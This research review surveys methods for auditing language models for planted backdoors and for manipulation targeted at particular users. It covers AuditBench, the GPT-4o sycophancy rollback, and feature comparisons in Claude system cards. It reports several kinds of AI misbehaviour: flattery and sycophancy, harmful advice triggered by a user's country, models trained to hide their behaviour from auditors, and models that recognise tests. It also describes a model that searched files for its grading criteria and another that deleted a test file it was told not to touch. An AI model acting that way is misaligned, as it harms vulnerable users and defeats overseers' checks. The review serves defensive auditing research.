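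In Qwen3-8B, the researchers did this for three backdoors. One made the model obey harmful requests, another made it answer with a threat about being watched, and the third locked the model behind a password. Five features appeared in the top ten for at least two of the three backdoors. They then used these features to steer models with other backdoors, which they had not used to find the features.

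One of those is unusually close to targeting a group of users, because the model gives harmful advice when the prompt places the user in a particular country. For example, a parent in Singapore whose child has swallowed a cleaning product gets dangerous instructions. Subtracting one of the five features reduced this harmful advice by 81%. Adding a different one produced it on 78% of prompts without the trigger. No single feature worked on every backdoor, and the effects were weaker when the researchers had planted the behaviour by editing the weights directly.

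They also trained a small classifier to detect triggered prompts, using features from the harmful-request backdoor, and applied it unchanged to other backdoors. They measured its performance by AUROC, the chance that a random triggered prompt scores higher than a random clean one, where guessing gives 0.5. The average AUROC for each of the six models, which had 4 to 32 billion parameters, ranged from 0.60 to 0.81. Directions taken from the difference in weights scored between 0.25 and 0.63.

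An AUROC of 0.8 is good for a classifier that has never seen the backdoor, but it would be of limited use for finding a small group of users. Suppose 2% of conversations are triggered, and the scores for triggered and clean conversations follow bell curves of equal width. A threshold that catches half the triggered conversations would also flag about 12% of the clean ones, so only about one in 12 flagged conversations would be triggered.

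Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the five features represent switching from one mode of behaviour to another, though they say the features' exact role is unclear. They compared each backdoored model with a clean one but not with a matched control, so their comparison doesn't rule out that a model that had learned to switch between two harmless styles would use the same features.

### Dispositions instead of triggers

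Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model. Many of them come closer to manipulation than a backdoor does, and four are especially relevant:

- **Flattery.** The model always compliments the user, in ways that seem sensible and appropriate.
- **Emotional bond.** It steers conversations to make the user attached to it.
- **Defer to users.** It agrees with users' mild mistakes and affirms their serious ones.
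- **Contextual optimism.** It gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treats everyone else normally.

The researchers taught each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations designed to bring out the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents reporting that evaluators had seen the model behave this way. They then trained the models not to admit to the behaviour, using either supervised fine-tuning or KTO with confessions labelled as undesirable replies. With 14 behaviours, two ways of teaching them and two ways of hiding them, they had 56 models.

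The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model being tested and use one additional tool, and at the end it listed ten guesses about the planted behaviour. An attempt succeeded if a judge model found the correct behaviour among the guesses. The agent made 16 attempts for each combination of model and tool.

| What the agent could use | Success rate over all models |
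|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's message instead of its own, and in prefilling, it continues a reply that someone else has begun. The agent used all three methods poorly on its own, but they became the best tools in the test when a helper model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time.

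The way a model had learned its behaviour mattered at least as much as the tool. Text completion with a helper succeeded 86.6% of the time on document-trained models whose behaviour was hidden with supervised fine-tuning, and 82.6% of the time when it was hidden with KTO. Models that had learned from conversations and were then trained with KTO were the hardest, with an average success rate of 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat on them by more than 2.1 percentage points. This is discouraging because training on thumbs up and thumbs down also uses conversations and KTO.

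### Why the internal tools did worse

Five tools used the model's internals: a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the logit lens, an "activation oracle" (a language model trained to describe activations) and two kinds of steering. On models that had learned the behaviour from documents and were then trained with supervised fine-tuning to hide it, these tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned it from conversations and were trained to hide it the same way, the rate stayed at about 34%. On models trained with KTO to hide the behaviour, the agent did between three and four percentage points worse with an internal tool than with chat alone.

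Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap, meaning that a tool can produce relevant evidence without helping the agent. Some tools misled the agent. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating them.

Even accurate evidence could be hard to interpret. One model secretly wrote programs that recognized the test cases instead of solving the problem. The SAE provided a real clue, features for the input format of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding. The SAE did help with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found the scepticism in eight of 16 attempts with the SAE and one of 16 without it.

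The poor results may be due as much to the design of the tools as to the approach. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that a different way of steering towards honesty found 83–91% of the behaviours in document-trained AuditBench models, compared with 35–39% for the original honesty tool. This roughly matches the best conversational tool, although document-trained models are the easiest kind to audit.

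None of the agent's five internal tools compared the trained model with the original Llama, so AuditBench is evidence about examining one model at a time and doesn't directly test model diffing. Three of the tools read activations on 50 generic prompts. They could reveal a behaviour that depends on the user only if it also affected the activations on those prompts.

That may explain why no internal tool helped with contextual optimism, the behaviour most like targeted manipulation. The agent rarely found it through chat alone either. With user sampling and a helper, it succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained one. The behaviour had been hidden in both models with supervised fine-tuning. When the model wrote the user's side of the conversation, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then posed as researchers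 from different companies and saw that the model favoured one of them.

The same method might work on a model trained on user ratings, because it can suggest which users to try, so nobody has to guess. But Anthropic researchers featured prominently in the material used to plant the behaviour. If gameable users supplied only 2% of the training conversations, the rating-trained model might seldom invent one.

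### Checking that the planted behaviour is there

A detection test is unfair if the model doesn't show the behaviour that the auditor is supposed to find. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) checked for this problem in 13 smaller AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B. They set two criteria in advance. Each model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to bring it out. It also had to do so more often than ordinary Qwen3-14B, with the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference above 20 percentage points.

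Only seven of the 13 passed, including emotional bond and contextual optimism but not flattery or deferring to users. Someone who tests a sycophancy detection method on those two Qwen models could therefore blame the method for missing behaviour that the models barely show.

The check doesn't invalidate the main AuditBench results, which come from the larger Llama models. Sheshadri and colleagues found that all of these models showed their planted behaviour more than the original Llama did. The flattery failure may also be partly because Kane and colleagues looked for unearned praise of poor work, while AuditBench describes flattery that is sensible and appropriate.

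Their test prompts for contextual optimism are a good template for testing whether a model responds differently to different users. In the published example, someone on a safety team describes a badly designed evaluation and asks whether it is solid enough to present to the board. The prompt has two versions, which differ only in whether the person works at Anthropic or OpenAI.

Kane and colleagues then used the seven models to test their own detection method. They fine-tuned a model on obvious examples of a suspected behaviour but let only a small, random fraction of the trainable weights change. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden context should learn to show it in every context faster than a model that doesn't. When 10–20% of the trainable weights could change, all seven models learned faster than ordinary Qwen3-14B.

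For contextual optimism, the training examples had nothing to do with Anthropic. In one, a bookshop manager wants to keep a new window display that has reduced visitor numbers, and the reply enthusiastically agrees. The model that secretly favoured one company's staff learned this habit faster than the original. An auditor could therefore detect favouritism without knowing who benefits from it, but would have to guess what form it takes. The method also can't identify the context that triggers the behaviour, and Kane and colleagues have not established how often it raises false alarms.

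### How close these cases come to targeted manipulation

A user's dependence on a chatbot comes in degrees, and the evidence for it may be spread over several messages, whereas a trigger phrase is either in the prompt or not. Results from Petrowitsch and colleagues suggest that a less definite trigger makes the planted behaviour less clear-cut. When the trigger was a code string, their models mentioned whales on 94% of prompts containing it and on no others. When the trigger was classical music, they did so on 79% of relevant prompts and 2% of the rest. Williams and colleagues' therapy model was less selective still when the cue emerged only during the conversation. Its behaviour would be considerably harder to detect with a method that depends on a clean separation between triggered and ordinary inputs.

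Broader triggers make planted backdoors more like learned manipulation. The Musk backdoor still worked 97% of the time when the prompt referred to him by a description that was absent from training, so it responded to the person rather than to a particular string. In the Singapore and Anthropic cases, the trigger is a fact about the user. But those users state their country or employer outright, whereas a model would have to infer that a user is easily led.

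The training is less realistic than the triggers, because nearly all these models learned the behaviour by copying examples or reading descriptions of it. Training on ratings only reinforces what a model already produces, so it may change the model's internals less. Still, Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor detected nearly every use of the backdoors that models had learned through RLHF. This suggests that learning from feedback doesn't by itself make a backdoor hard to find, at least when the trigger is a fixed phrase.

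AuditBench is harder than the real problem in one way, because its models had extra training to keep them from disclosing their planted behaviour. Training on user ratings includes no such step, so an auditor might learn about the manipulation just by asking the model. This is least likely to work for models that learned from conversations, since most of those in AuditBench did not reliably disclose their behaviour even before the extra training.

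## What developers have reported about deployed models

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users too much. The update was trained partly on user ratings, so the case is more realistic than those in which researchers plant a behaviour, but OpenAI's accounts don't compare the model's internals before and after training. Anthropic has published such comparisons for several Claude models. It was looking mainly for problems other than manipulation, and one finding was that a model had increasingly come to represent its safety tests as fake.

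### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April, when 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

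OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. According to its longer account of 2 May, OpenAI trains its chat models by reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the use of memory and newer training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

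OpenAI did not publish how much weight it gave each signal, but an invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply one point above a flattering one, while users' ratings put the flattering reply two points ahead. If ratings have 20% of the weight, the honest reply wins by 0.4 points. If they have 40%, the flattering reply wins by 0.2, even though the main signal's scores are the same. OpenAI wrote that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable answers and had "likely" amplified the shift.

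OpenAI's release tests were badly suited to catching sycophancy. In a trial with a small number of real users, OpenAI looked at thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of answers and usage patterns, so it was partly judging the update by the same kind of signal it had just used in training. Its other tests generally showed good results, but none of those it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers studying emotional reliance and the mirroring of users' views, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add sycophancy tests and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch.

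### Ratings, but no evidence of targeting

Neither account mentions looking inside the model, although Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's features at OpenAI that same year. OpenAI may also have had suitable models to compare, because it tests many training changes separately before combining them. A version without the thumbs signal would be close to a matched control for a version with only that signal added. But if the sycophancy appeared only when the changes were combined, comparing those two versions might not reveal it. OpenAI would then need to compare the full update with a version that left out only the thumbs signal.

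The episode shows that a sycophantic model can pass a leading developer's release tests, and makes it plausible that ratings contributed to the sycophancy. It doesn't show that the model singled out particular users. A model that encourages everybody will also encourage someone in a mental health crisis, and may harm that person far more than others. OpenAI reported no paired test comparing different kinds of users.

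The closest hint that deployed models exploit easily led users comes from OpenAI's observations about memory. OpenAI had seen cases in which a user's stored memories made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory increased it broadly. Jain and colleagues' results with stored profiles make such an effect plausible, at least for some models. But a model could simply be agreeing more with any user it has information about, whether or not they are easily led. One of OpenAI's planned remedies was more personalization, which gives users more control but will also make it harder to distinguish harmful differences in treatment from intended ones.

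### What changed inside Claude Sonnet 4.5

Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe how they tested it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 includes what the company believed was the first audit of a frontier model's internals before release. Anthropic trained an SAE on the middle layer of a checkpoint from post-training (the training that turns a base model into an assistant) and confirmed that the SAE worked about as well on other checkpoints. The company then compared each feature's average strength over tokens in an early post-training checkpoint and in the final model.

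The comparison used eight sets of prompts. Four tempted the model to misbehave while it worked as an agent, and one asked for its opinions. Two others, random pretraining documents and ordinary chat questions, served mainly as controls. The last was a small, hand-written set for sycophancy that tested how the model responds to people with severe mental illness or delusional beliefs, who are among those a manipulative model might exploit.

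The table shows notable features among the ten that rose most, with their ranks.

| Prompts | Features that rose |
|---|---|
| Invented temptations to misbehave | Fake or suspicious content (1), machine-generated text (9) |
| Blackmail | Machine-generated text (1), rationalism and AI safety (2), fake or suspicious content (5), fictional content (7) |
| Research sabotage | Fake or suspicious content (1), machine-generated text (8) |
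| Financial crimes | Fake or suspicious content (3), rationalism and AI safety (9) |
| Sycophancy | Explanatory technical language (1), helpful and accommodating responses (2), factual information (4), balanced discussion (10) |
| Ordinary chat questions | Mostly the formatting of conversations |

Anthropic concluded that the model increasingly represented the misbehaviour tests as artificial. For the invented scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave, Anthropic measured the features only on the prompts, so they can't simply reflect something the model had already written about being tested. But those scenarios closely resembled training scenarios. Without a matched control, it is impossible to say how much of the rise came from what Anthropic rewarded and how much from the model's familiarity with this kind of prompt.

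Features for mystical and often harmful AI characters became less active on the misbehaviour tests, as did a feature for jailbreaks that describe misaligned AIs. Wang and colleagues saw roughly the opposite when they trained GPT-4o on bad advice.

The sycophancy result is harder to interpret. Anthropic linked the rise in features for factual explanation to its behavioural tests, in which Sonnet 4.5 was much less sycophantic than earlier Claude models. This link is plausible, but the feature with the second-largest rise was for accommodating responses, which could just as easily suggest more sycophancy. An automated system wrote most of the feature labels, and Anthropic did not report steering with any of these features to test their effects.

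Anthropic also used logit amplification, which exaggerates the changes training made to a model's next-token scores. The amplified model was blunter and sometimes began replies to mistaken users by offering a "reality check". Anthropic warned that measures against sycophancy could lead to rudeness if taken too far.

The unamplified model sometimes overcorrected too. It put the share of Americans deficient in vitamin D at 25–40% when a simulated user claimed 10%, and at 5–25% when the user claimed 70%. The user's claim still seems to have determined the answer, but in the opposite direction. A sycophancy test might count both answers as good because the model disagreed with the user.

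### Testing the features that rose

To test whether the evaluation features affected behaviour, Anthropic subtracted them from the model's activations during the tests. It also tried six related features and four directions built from pairs of prompts, such as one describing a fictional scenario and one a real scenario. On 100 invented scenarios that tempted it to misbehave, the unmodified model said it was being tested more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved. Subtracting any of the directions made it mention testing less often. Some also made it misbehave, in at most 8–9% of cases, while subtracting ten random features never did. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved about 11% of the time when unmodified.

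The effect varied between tests. Misbehaviour rose from zero to a few percent in the research sabotage scenarios but stayed at zero in the financial crime scenarios. Recognizing tests therefore seems to explain some, but not all, of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour.

The same features were poor at predicting individual replies. Anthropic sampled ten replies per prompt, for the same 100 prompts, from the earlier checkpoint, which misbehaved more often. Among replies that did not mention a test, the features distinguished good behaviour from bad only slightly better than chance. They did even worse when Anthropic measured them on the prompt alone. A feature can evidently change how often a model misbehaves and still be nearly useless for predicting which conversations it will misbehave in. This would be a serious weakness when searching for manipulation, because an auditor needs to know which users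 are affected.

### Claude Opus 4.5 and the trouble with labels

Two months later, Anthropic repeated the comparison on a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5. Its *System Card* (2025) lists features that changed between an early post-training checkpoint and the final model. On sycophancy prompts, features for hedged answers and for scientific explanations of the paranormal became more active, while one for expressing appreciation and empathy to users became less active. Anthropic took these changes as signs of less sycophancy. The drop in that last feature could also mean that the model had become colder towards people who needed support, and the feature's label isn't enough to tell which interpretation is right.

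Activation of storytelling features rose on the misbehaviour tests. Anthropic suggested that the model might increasingly be treating the scenarios as fiction or role-play, but said the significance was unclear.

It also monitored a chosen set of features on a sample of conversations from reinforcement learning. Features for deception and evaluation awareness did not become substantially more active during training, but a feature for blunt speech did, perhaps as a by-product of training against sycophancy. Another feature, which makes the words "loyal" and "faithful" more likely, rose sharply early in post-training. It was active on formatting marks, seemingly random parts of images and some of the words Claude uses to introduce itself. Reading these contexts made it doubtful that the rise showed excessive devotion to users, as an auditor might otherwise suspect.

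### Monitoring and a failed attribution in 2026

Anthropic used a wider range of tools in later system cards. For Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, it used SAE features along with models that describe activations in words. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April, it monitored features during reinforcement learning on a much larger scale than before. It chose features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and distress, and recorded each feature's highest activation in every sampled conversation. It flagged conversations above the 99th percentile of a reference set, used Claude to group them and discard uninteresting ones, and had people review the most worrying groups.

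This suits rare behaviour better than the earlier averages do. If a model manipulated users in 2% of conversations, and a feature flagged half of those and 1% of the rest, about half of the flagged conversations would involve manipulation. With dozens of features, each adding its own false positives, that share would be much lower.

The feature labels could still be misleading. A feature labelled "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched a computer's files for its grading criteria, which was misbehaviour but did not involve manipulating a person.

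Anthropic then tried to find out which internal changes had caused a range of bad behaviours. It took transcripts in which the trained model had misbehaved, cut them off just before the bad action, and had both the base model and the trained model continue them. The trained model cheated on tasks and exceeded its instructions more often than the base model, but was modestly less likely to deceive or take destructive actions. The transcripts came from the trained model's failures, so they may exaggerate what training added. They may also have contained earlier signs of misbehaviour that the base model could continue.

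Anthropic largely failed to explain these changes through features. The effect of steering with a feature often changed during post-training, so a rise in the feature's strength did not have a fixed meaning. Anthropic also did not find a clear relationship between how much a feature's strength changed and how much steering with it affected behaviour. Wang et al. and Vetter et al. had also found that the features that rose most were often not the ones that mattered. In some cases a simple text search of the training data was more useful, because it found examples in which nearly the same action was rewarded.

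When a model was searching for login credentials, steering it with a feature for unsafe code made it refuse to continue, apparently because the feature also represented the action as wrong. Steering with a manipulation feature might likewise make a model more careful, so an auditor shouldn't dismiss a feature just because steering with it doesn't produce manipulation.

SAEs can miss a concept. In one training conversation, Mythos Preview deleted a test file it had been told not to modify. Descriptions of its activations suggested that, on about 10% of the tokens, it was considering how a grader would react, but Anthropic found no SAE feature for this and suspected that the SAE's dictionary was too small. The descriptions can include invented details. Even so, the absence of deception features from the Sonnet 4.5 comparison is weak reassurance, as Anthropic acknowledged at the time.

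### Users in distress

In one Mythos Preview test, the model acted as an assistant for a fictional credit union. A customer asked to add a beneficiary, then hinted that they might not live long. The model inferred a risk of suicide and gently mentioned crisis lines. Its written reasoning treated the customer as a real person throughout, but descriptions of its activations referred to a safety test and to an assistant being judged "against a rubric".

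The example raises a problem for any test that compares answers to dependent and independent users, although Anthropic did not establish that the model would have treated a real customer worse. If a model identifies the dependent user as part of a test, it may give careful advice that it wouldn't give in an ordinary conversation, and the test would then miss the difference an auditor is looking for.

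By June 2026, Anthropic was reporting significant rates of evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5, which the model did not always state. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published that month, measures this awareness with probes on the model's activations. The probes could identify fully invented scenarios but could not distinguish tests built from real coding sessions from the sessions themselves. When Anthropic asked the model directly how realistic each conversation was, it did better than the probes on the tests based on real sessions. Tests based on real conversations with distressed users might therefore be harder to recognize than invented ones, but a model might still recognize them.

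The alignment assessment in the Sonnet 5 card reports no comparison of features between checkpoints. Its evidence on sycophancy is behavioural and comes from about 2,900 automated investigations. Sonnet 5 was less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 and less likely to encourage delusions. But it was somewhat more likely to deceive users when a business deploying it asked it to, for example by promoting a product without revealing that it had been told to, though this remained rare.

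Anthropic also had another Claude model review a draft of this assessment. The model's initial feedback was that the draft left out two areas where Sonnet 5 had become worse at following guidelines for messages to suicidal users. Anthropic considered the subject outside the assessment's scope, and the card covers suicide and self-harm in a separate section.

These scores could easily miss targeted manipulation. A judge model rates nearly every investigation for sycophancy, including those on largely unrelated subjects, so the average would barely change if a model treated a few users much worse. Anthropic also measures how consistently a model behaves, but only by repeating the same or similar scenarios, so a model that reliably exploited dependent users and helped everyone else could get an excellent consistency score.

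### Why outsiders can't settle the question

Nobody outside Anthropic can rerun these comparisons, because the company has not released the models' weights or the intermediate checkpoints. Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, eight days to test an early version of Opus 4.5 before release. The institute mainly tested whether the model would sabotage safety research, and its published findings cover the model's behaviour, not its internals.

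Access to the same checkpoints would still not let researchers isolate the effect of ratings. Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 with human feedback, AI feedback and other methods, any of which could have contributed to the differences between the early checkpoint and the final model. The prompts also targeted risks that Anthropic already had in mind. Even the sycophancy set, which featured vulnerable users, did not include the same requests from less suggestible people for comparison.

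## How manipulation aimed at some users could be isolated

No published study seems to have looked inside a model before and after training on user ratings to see whether it had learned to treat some users differently. Related work goes back at least to *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2023), and Sinha and colleagues examined models trained with KTO, the method suited to thumbs-up data. But to compare training methods, they followed one "anchor" feature in each model family, chosen for having the highest average activation over all prompts. That rule would almost never pick a feature that responds to 2% of users. The test below is therefore a proposal, and its feature strengths are illustrative.

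Training on ratings might change how the model represents a user's traits, such as dependence on the chatbot. It might instead teach the model a new strategy, such as making a relapse sound reasonable. Or the model might already have both the representation and the strategy, and training might only link them, so that signs of dependence lead to encouragement.

### What chat models already represent about their users

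In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues found directions in several open chat models that correspond to the user's apparent gender, age, education and socioeconomic status. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) trained a linear probe for each such attribute at every layer, and included a "no information" answer for users who had revealed nothing.

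High probe accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because the words of a conversation may give the attribute away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore compares each probe with a simple classifier that sees only the text:

share recovered = (probe accuracy − text-only accuracy) / (1 − text-only accuracy)

Garg applied this to earlier probes from Chen's team, which had read the same four attributes from Llama 2 with accuracies of 0.94–0.98. The text-only classifier scored 0.92–0.98. With a probe at 0.96 and a text-only score of 0.95, the share recovered is 20%, but a one-point error in the text-only score would change it to zero or 33%. The people in these conversations were role-played to reveal their attributes, so Garg concludes that the scores neither establish nor rule out that the model has an internal picture of the user.

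Changing the representation and watching the model's behaviour change is more convincing. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, did this with two frozen copies of the same model. One copy processed a conversation, and a small trained map compressed its last activation into 128 numbers. A second map added those numbers to the activations of the other copy, which was given only a multiple-choice question about the user. The researchers trained the two maps until the second copy's answers matched the model's answers when given the conversation. Any specific information about the user had to reach the second copy through the 128 numbers.

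They covered 13 attributes in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Some are close to what a manipulative model would need to know about a user, such as whether they trust AI, are under stress, or want confirmation instead of the truth. Shifting the 128 numbers towards a different value of an attribute flipped Llama 3.1 8B's answer about the user 78% of the time, compared with 21% for ordinary steering and 13% for a random direction. But the edits also flipped answers about the other attributes 37% of the time.

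These beliefs affect refusals as well as quiz answers. When Holmov and colleagues made Llama represent the user's intent as benign instead of adversarial, its refusal rate on the same harmful requests fell from 98% to 62%.

In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) define a model's belief about a user by the model's later behaviour. If a user asks where to renew a driving licence and the model names an office in Tokyo, then by this definition it believes the user lives in Japan. They trained another language model, the decoder, to answer questions about the user from the first model's activations. On real conversations, the decoder's answers about gender matched the gender implied by Llama's behaviour 73% of the time and the user's actual gender 61% of the time. Asking Llama directly gave the actual gender 56% of the time.

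Current frontier models also respond differently depending on who they infer is writing. *User Awareness in Frontier Models* (2026) reports that models including Claude Sonnet 5 can be less suspicious of potentially harmful requests when they recognize the user as a particular AI researcher. The models rarely mention this in their written reasoning.

None of these studies measured how easily a user can be led. The closest traits they studied are trust in AI and a wish for confirmation, and there is fairly good evidence that ordinary chat models represent both.

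### Why the link may be all that changes

If the original model can already recognize a dependent user and write encouragement, ratings only need to connect the two. In a very simple version of this,

encouragement = a + w × dependence

where dependence is 1 for a gameable user and 0 for anyone else. Suppose that a is 0.18 and w is 0.02 before training, and that they are 0.20 and 0.75 afterwards. The encouragement feature then averages 0.20 for gameable users and 0.18 for others before training, and 0.95 and 0.20 after it. Both features exist in both models and point in the same directions. Almost all of the change is in w, which is not a feature.

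A researcher who searched for new features could therefore find nothing, even with a crosscoder, which tends to miss rare behaviour.

Studies of other kinds of fine-tuning suggest this is plausible. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (2026) compares Llama 3.1 8B with a cybersecurity model of the same architecture that decides whether to block commands written in PowerShell, a Windows scripting language. Fine-tuning kept an existing circuit (a set of connected components that carries out a task), concentrated its effect in fewer attention heads, and tied PowerShell terms to the decision to block. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) tracks circuits for five mathematical tasks across ten fine-tuning checkpoints. For most tasks, the circuits reproduced over 80% of the model's behaviour even before fine-tuning, when the model was much worse at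 the tasks.

A model can also represent a trait but make little use of it. According to *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model separates users into four age groups internally but rarely acts on the information. Training on ratings could lead a model to use a representation like this more.

The hypothesis may still be wrong for some models. When the signs of gameability are faint, a model has to get better at detecting them before it can exploit them, so training might also sharpen its representation of the trait.

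If training changes the link between dependence and encouragement, it makes sense to compare the models' computations as well as their activations. Barez and colleagues describe work from 2026 that does this with transcoders, sparse networks that predict an MLP's output from its input. The researchers trained them to approximate the difference between an MLP's computation in a base model and in its fine-tuned version. Ideally, one transcoder feature would respond to dependence and add encouragement. The method would miss the link if attention layers implemented it instead of MLPs.

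### Two models and two groups of users

A simpler way to measure the link is to run both models on conversations with both kinds of user and record each feature's average strength. The strengths from the example above give this table:

| Users | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gameable | 0.20 | 0.95 | +0.75 |
| Others | 0.18 | 0.20 | +0.02 |

The quantity of interest is the difference of the differences:

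D = (0.95 − 0.20) − (0.20 − 0.18) = 0.73

This is exactly the change in w. A feature that rose from 0.20 to 0.60 for everybody would have a D of zero.

Averaging over all users almost erases the effect. If 2% of users are gameable, the feature's average is 0.02 × 0.20 + 0.98 × 0.18 = 0.180 before training and 0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.20 = 0.215 after. The shift is only about 0.035, and more than half of it comes from the small change among the other 98%.

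For the same reason, the researcher can't sample users at random. Suppose the feature's strength has a standard deviation of 0.5 between conversations. With 100 conversations from each group, the standard error of D is about 0.10, so a D of 0.73 is clearly distinguishable from zero. A random sample of 100 conversations would include only about two from gameable users, which would raise the standard error to about 0.5.

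Even with balanced groups, some unaffected features in a large dictionary will look affected by chance. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 135 of 100,000 unaffected features will have a D more than three standard errors above zero. The researcher should therefore choose candidates on one set of conversations and measure them again on another.

### Sound ratings and matched prompts

A large D doesn't show that the ratings caused the change, so the researcher also needs a matched control, trained with ratings that reward good advice to every user, and several random seeds for each model.

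Suppose the encouragement feature ends at 0.35 for gameable users and 0.22 for others in the control. The control's D is then (0.35 − 0.20) − (0.22 − 0.18) = 0.11, which leaves 0.73 − 0.11 = 0.62 to attribute to the harmful ratings. The strengths before training cancel out, so subtracting the control's final gap between the two groups (0.13) from the harmful model's (0.75) also gives 0.62. The original model is still needed to tell whether harmful ratings created the gap or sound ratings removed one that was already there.

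An outsider who can't train a control has a weaker alternative. Barez and colleagues describe a method that continues training a base model's SAE in stages. One version first gives the SAE the base model's activations on the fine-tuning data, then the fine-tuned model's activations on the original data, and finally the fine-tuned model's activations on the fine-tuning data. This helps separate features that reflect new text from features that reflect a changed model. The method can't isolate the effect of the ratings from the effects of everything else in the same training stage.

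The prompts need to be chosen as carefully as the models. Williams and colleagues mostly trained on different descriptions and messages for the two kinds of user, so a feature could separate the groups by responding to what the users wrote about. Their paired examples, which change only the traits, are a better basis for measuring D. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) applies the same idea to sycophancy, which it defines as a change of answer caused by the user's stated belief. Agreeing with a user doesn't count if the model would have given the same answer when the belief wasn't stated.

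The judge that scores the replies can also distort the comparison. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, the judge counted encouragement to overeat or overspend as harmful only if it could see that the user was gullible. If the judge sees users' traits, identical replies to two users can receive different scores, and the model will appear to target one of them. A researcher should hide the traits from the judge when testing whether the replies differ, then judge separately how much harm each reply could do to that user.

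Testing with stated traits may not be enough, either. Holmov and colleagues found that probes trained on explicit cues scored 0.98–0.99 (out of 1) on similar cues but only 0.39–0.43 on beliefs that models formed from natural conversations. A feature found with descriptions like "overly dependent on the chatbot" might therefore not activate when a real user's dependence is only implied by his messages. The test should include pairs in which the trait emerges over several messages.

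### Swapping activations between users and models

A feature with a large D might accompany manipulation without causing it. Activation patching tests for a cause by copying an activation from one run of a model into another:

1. Run the trained model on the dependent user's prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the independent user's prompt, but replace the activation at one layer and position with the saved one.
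3. Let the model finish its reply, and check whether the advice has changed.
4. Repeat for other layers and positions, then swap in the opposite direction.

A convenient measure is

share restored = (patched rate − independent rate) / (dependent rate − independent rate)

Suppose the model encourages a relapse in 80% of replies to the dependent user and 5% of replies to the independent one. If the patch raises the second figure to 65%, it restores 60 of the 75 percentage points between the two users, or 80% of the difference. The patched activation then carries most of the information that changes the advice.

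*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) uses this method on ordinary sycophancy. It ran models on questions with and without a user's opinion and swapped activations at the layer where the runs began to diverge. Replacing the opinion run's activation with the plain run's reduced a Llama model's sycophancy by 36%. The reverse swap raised sycophancy to 47%, although the prompt contained no opinion.

Swapping activations between the original and the trained model could also show which of the three possible changes occurred. The table gives the results expected if only one change occurred. The first two tests must use a layer after the model represents the trait but before it selects a strategy.

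| Test | Trait representation changed | Link changed | Strategy is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the original model's trait activations into the trained model | Targeting weakens | Targeting continues | Targeting continues |
| Put the trained model's trait activations into the original model | Targeting appears | No targeting | No targeting |
| Steer the original model towards the strategy | It manipulates | It manipulates | Little effect |

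Swapping activations between the two models is reliable only if the activations remain broadly compatible after training. The researcher can check this by swapping activations on ordinary prompts, where the replies should barely change.

Steering then tests whether a single direction is responsible. The most relevant precedent is *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026). The researchers wrote pairs of conversations that covered the same topics and ended with a request for five films, but only one of each pair hinted at the user's race, gender or age. They used patching to find the layers that carried the effect of the hints. In the strongest case, the size of the activation difference at those layers had a 0.87 correlation with how much the recommendations changed.

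To remove a hint's influence, they applied

new h = h − α × (h · v) × v

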